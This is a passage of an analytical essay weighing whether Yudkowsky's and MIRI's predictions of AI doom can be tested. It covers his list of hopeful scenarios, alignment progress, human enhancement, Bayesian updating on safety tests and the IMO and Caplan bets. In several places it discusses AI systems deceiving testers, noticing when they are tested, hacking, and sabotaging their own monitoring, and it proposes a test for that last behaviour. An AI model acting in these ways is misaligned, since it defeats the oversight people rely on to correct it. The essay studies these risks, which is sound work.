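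Yudkowsky warned readers not to be impressed by the number of stories. People tend to give an outcome more total probability when it is split into many versions and they rate each one. Somebody who would give good outcomes 10% as a whole might give each of fifteen stories 2% and arrive at 30%. Yudkowsky also added a joke option in which the length of the list itself makes good outcomes more likely. One trader replied that his arguments for doom wouldn't affect reality either.

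His definition of "okay" was also much stricter than his standard in 2022, when he counted any survivors as success. It required that existing people not die or suffer some other awful fate, and that the future achieve at least 20% of its maximum possible value. In the discussion of his post announcing the question, *Manifold*, he called the 20% figure arbitrary and personal. One reader thought it disingenuous to predict a bad outcome for humans and then count a civilisation spanning hundreds of galaxies as bad. Another pointed out that the list paid little attention to the possibility that AGI will be less powerful than people fear.

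The list shows that Yudkowsky could describe specific ways he could be wrong. People couldn't confirm most of them in time. They could partly check option I as each new model arrived, but nobody would know that option C was true until after the first critical try.

### Has anyone met the conditions?

Some observers think recent progress supports the more hopeful stories. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, AI has advanced in smaller steps than some people feared, which lets researchers correct their methods as they go. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. In 2026 the forum post *Have we already lost?* argued that improvised methods of alignment and control had gone further than some people expected. It also called it plausible that many test results hold outside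 the tests, even though models increasingly notice when they are being tested.

These may be positive model violations, depending on what Yudkowsky expected from AI at this level. His list allows for weak systems that behave well until they become dangerous, so he can accept all of this good news without abandoning his forecast for superintelligence. Leike's argument would count more against that forecast if it also applied to the point when an AI first becomes able to overpower its operators.

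MIRI's technical outlook had not improved by the end of 2025. MIRI repeated the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone will die. It called the situation "not hopeless" because superintelligence did not exist yet and people could still stop its development. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, added that the organisation's predictions about deception, hacking and unintended drives in AI systems were coming true.

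In its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI reported on interviews, six papers by its governance team and a memo about promising signs from China on AI governance. That autumn, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, pointing to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, the rogue AI incidents, and calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI's hope in these statements was political, as it was in 2024.

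### Enhancing people first

Soares and Yudkowsky would use a halt to enhance human intelligence first. Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and find a clever theory. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update quoted him as saying he no longer believed that 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough for the present civilisation. In 2022 he had allowed that ordinary science could succeed with a century and unlimited retries. Both statements can be true, because a halt gives researchers more time but doesn't let them survive a failed attempt to align a superintelligence and try again.

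MIRI also favors enhancement because regulators might find it very hard to tell when AI had become safe to develop again. It says enhancement or brain emulation would carry much lower risks, and success would be easier to recognize. This avoids part of the problem of deciding when to end a halt, though somebody would still have to judge the enhanced researchers' work.

One sceptic thought that anyone frightened of machines smarter than people should also be frightened of people with an IQ above 300, who would still have the ordinary human drive for status. Another reader answered that an AI may produce good outputs for reasons unrelated to kindness, whereas humans already care about one another to some extent. Moderate changes to the brain would probably leave that care intact. This is a good reason to trust moderately enhanced humans, but it gets weaker the further enhancement has to go.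 Uploading adds another danger, because whoever owns the server would have complete power over the person running on it.

Readers of the update disagreed about the biology of enhancing intelligence. One expected embryo selection to take decades or generations, and thought gene editing was unworkable because thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence. Another claimed that scientists already knew enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if the second reader was right, a child born next year would need around 25 years to become a researcher, and the median estimate among MIRI's staff was nine years until AGI. Enhancing embryos would therefore come too late without a long halt to AI development.

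A gain of 30 IQ points may not be enough either. It would raise someone from 130 to 160, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches if scores follow a normal curve. By that estimate, roughly a quarter of a million such people are already alive. Yudkowsky must therefore be hoping for much larger gains, or for far more people at that level to work on alignment. A MIRI staff member thought MIRI was unlikely to work on enhancement itself and would rather encourage others to do it.

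Trying enhancement would reveal little about whether Yudkowsky's technical judgment was right. He believes alignment is hard but has an answer, so his view would fit either success or failure by enhanced people. The clearest evidence against his 2024 position would be a solution from people who hadn't been enhanced.

### Who could show the authors wrong?

Anyone who thought they had found such a solution would need somebody to recognise it, but Yudkowsky argues in items 37 to 43 that hardly anyone could.

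Yudkowsky begins with the familiar story of a young scientist who ignores the warnings of older colleagues, finds the problem harder than expected, and becomes as cynical as they are. In 1956, for example, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop thought a selected group could make a significant advance on AI in one summer. Their mistake killed nobody, but if the first major failure in alignment kills everyone, nobody will survive to become cynical and warn others. He therefore tells researchers to become cynical straight away.

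The logic is sound if you can predict that you will become more pessimistic, because there is no point in waiting to adopt a view you already expect to hold. But researchers can't be sure they will become more pessimistic. Some problems that look impossible turn out to need only one missing idea, as Yudkowsky suggests with his story about the ReLU.

Yudkowsky then says that alignment researchers mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field can't recognise real progress. He thinks another billion dollars would mostly produce noise, and that hiring famous scientists wouldn't solve this because many of them come from fields where experiments quickly show who is right. He says funders can't tell good work from bad unless he checks it, and he doesn't have the stamina to do that. He would have more hope in promising large payments for good work after it has been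 done, but someone would still have to judge the work. Item 42 adds that no existing plan survives once he points out its obvious flaws.

If all of this is true, a researcher who claims a breakthrough can't cite publication, funding or colleagues' approval as evidence. A successful experiment wouldn't settle the matter either, because a weak AI's good behavior may not carry over to a stronger one, and a strong AI may be deceiving its testers. In the title of their 2025 criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu call its stories of doom unfalsifiable.

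The weight of Yudkowsky's verdict on a plan depends on how often he would accept a good one. Suppose one plan in ten is sound. If a critic rejects every flawed plan and half of the sound ones, a rejection lowers the chance that a plan is sound from 10% to about 5%. If the critic rejects everything, the chance stays at 10%. Readers can't tell which critic Yudkowsky resembles without seeing how he judges plans whose quality is already known. He could, for example, be tested on old computer security designs that have since held up or failed, provided he didn't recognise them.

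Yudkowsky publishes the flaws he finds, so readers can check whether they are real, and Christiano and Pope have rejected some of them and given reasons. The charge therefore goes too far if it means that nobody can argue with him. In item 43 he says that when somebody raises a possible lethal problem, a healthy field responds with a plan for solving it or a reason why it shouldn't arise. He objects to people who shrug and say they will wait for experimental evidence. He also says that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction.

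### How much should good behaviour count?

Results from weaker AI systems should also count as evidence. Suppose a pessimist expects a model to pass a certain safety test 90% of the time and an optimist expects 99%. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in the pessimist from 50% to about 48% after a pass, and raise it to 91% after a failure. This is fair to the optimist because passes will be far more common than failures. After thirty independent tests with no failures, confidence in the pessimist should fall to about 5%.

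Yudkowsky can reply that thirty tests on weak models aren't independent evidence about a superintelligence, because they all leave open whether good behaviour will survive the change from one to the other. He is right that they can't justify the full fall to 5%. But a MIRI employee who cites deception and hacking as strong confirmation must also give improvements in honesty at least a little weight.

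A reviewer of the 2025 book made a related complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares never seem to update their views. Yudkowsky's early writing imagined hand-coded AI, and he has admitted that his long scepticism about neural networks was a mistake. Today's systems learn from human writing, which might have given them more human values, yet he and Soares reached the same conclusion.

The MIRI employee answered that the danger had never depended on a particular design. He thought any AI powerful enough to end wars or invent ways to prolong life would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks make this harder because developers train them without understanding their parts. He compared the forecast to predicting who will win a game against the chess program Stockfish, which is easy even though the moves are hard to predict.

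But people know that Stockfish wins from the enormous number of games it has played, and they know which goal it pursues. They have no such record for superintelligence. Another critic replied that MIRI claims everyone will almost certainly die, not merely that powerful AI is hard to make safe, and that the details of how AI systems work matter much more to the stronger claim.

The employee also thought it strange to require an airtight case that a new technology is dangerous when its builders don't have to make one that it is safe. He thought even an equal burden of proof would be an improvement. This is a good argument for caution while experts disagree, but it isn't evidence that extinction is more probable.

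### Is the pessimism locked in?

Bensinger denied in 2022 that MIRI would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved. In 2024 MIRI added that it wanted to build as few beliefs as possible into its identity, so that it could drop a typical MIRI belief that proved wrong.

MIRI has dropped several beliefs, including the belief that intelligence brings morality. Soares also became more hopeful after the Puerto Rico conference, but that was because he met cooperative people. It is harder to find a technical result that made him or Yudkowsky much more hopeful. This may be because they discount good results, or because they haven't seen one good enough.

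A MIRI staff member also accepted that if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI says, people should trust MIRI less, including on other subjects. But people would first have to agree that progress on alignment was real, and Yudkowsky himself doubts that they could tell.

Wei Dai, the commenter who supported a pause while doubting MIRI's pessimism, mainly accused MIRI of overconfidence. In 2011 he had argued that it was too confident it could quickly solve both AI capabilities and alignment. In 2024 he thought it was probably making the opposite mistake about alignment. He doubted that anyone could be so certain of the difficulty this far ahead, and the MIRI arguments he had read hadn't persuaded him otherwise. He also worried that a large publicity campaign that turned out to be wrong could discredit everyone who wanted a pause.

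MIRI's change of direction doesn't by itself answer Wei Dai's argument, because an organisation can abandon one overconfident view for another. But his argument is only against near-certainty.

A more specific reason for doubt is that many of the 10 to 20 people who had tried original approaches shared the same assumptions, so their failures may have a common cause. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that the approaches of newer groups, including Redwood and Anthropic, are also correlated with one another, although their work differs from MIRI's.

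Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that alignment is out of reach or that each independent approach has a 10% chance of solving it. If fifteen independent approaches then fail, the chance that alignment is within reach falls from 50% to about 17%. But if fifteen researchers shared assumptions and so tested only three independent approaches, it falls only to about 42%. A short record of failure is therefore weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Anyone who expects AGI soon still has reason to worry, though, because a solvable problem may not be solved in time.

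### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about one thing that outsiders could check. They bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Christiano described the bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

Even this fairly clear question caused arguments about its terms. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* required the AI to be built before the olympiad it attempted and to work under conditions such as time limits. Christiano had earlier given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He explained on Manifold that he had raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds, and that he had meant to bet on a gold medal. The market was to resolve to yes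 if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

The stake was one bit of "epistemic credit". Bits measure how much better one forecast did than the other. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% probability, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. After a gold medal, somebody who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano on such questions.

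On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that its AI had won gold, according to a comment on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. If the result met the terms, Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one, although he gave success only a 16% chance. The same discussion included a warning that a model might do well because it had seen very similar problems in training.

Christiano had said beforehand that he would see a gold medal as significant evidence that powerful AI was closer, and that it might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there is less time to solve alignment. But an AI can be excellent at mathematics whatever its goals are, so the medal is weak evidence about how hard those goals are to control. Mathematical ability might even help Christiano's plan for AI-assisted research, since proofs are relatively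 easy to check.

Yudkowsky also has a bet directly about doom with Caplan (2017), an economist who considers the worry fanciful. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. To someone certain the world will survive, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so a person who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate could take it without fearing AI.

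Survival past 2030 wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's technical judgment either. His claim is about what happens when somebody builds a superintelligence, so surviving without one doesn't test it. He has also been reluctant to name years, though he once acknowledged that his behaviour suggested a median date for AGI well before 2050.

A more relevant bet would be about whether good behaviour survives as a model becomes more capable. Developers could train a model not to sabotage its own monitoring, then build a much more capable model from it without repeating that training. Yudkowsky and Christiano would each estimate how likely the new model was to sabotage its monitoring, and the developers would then test it in situations it couldn't recognise as tests. The result still wouldn't settle what a superintelligence would do, but a series of such bets would show whose expectations were more accurate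 as AI approached that level.
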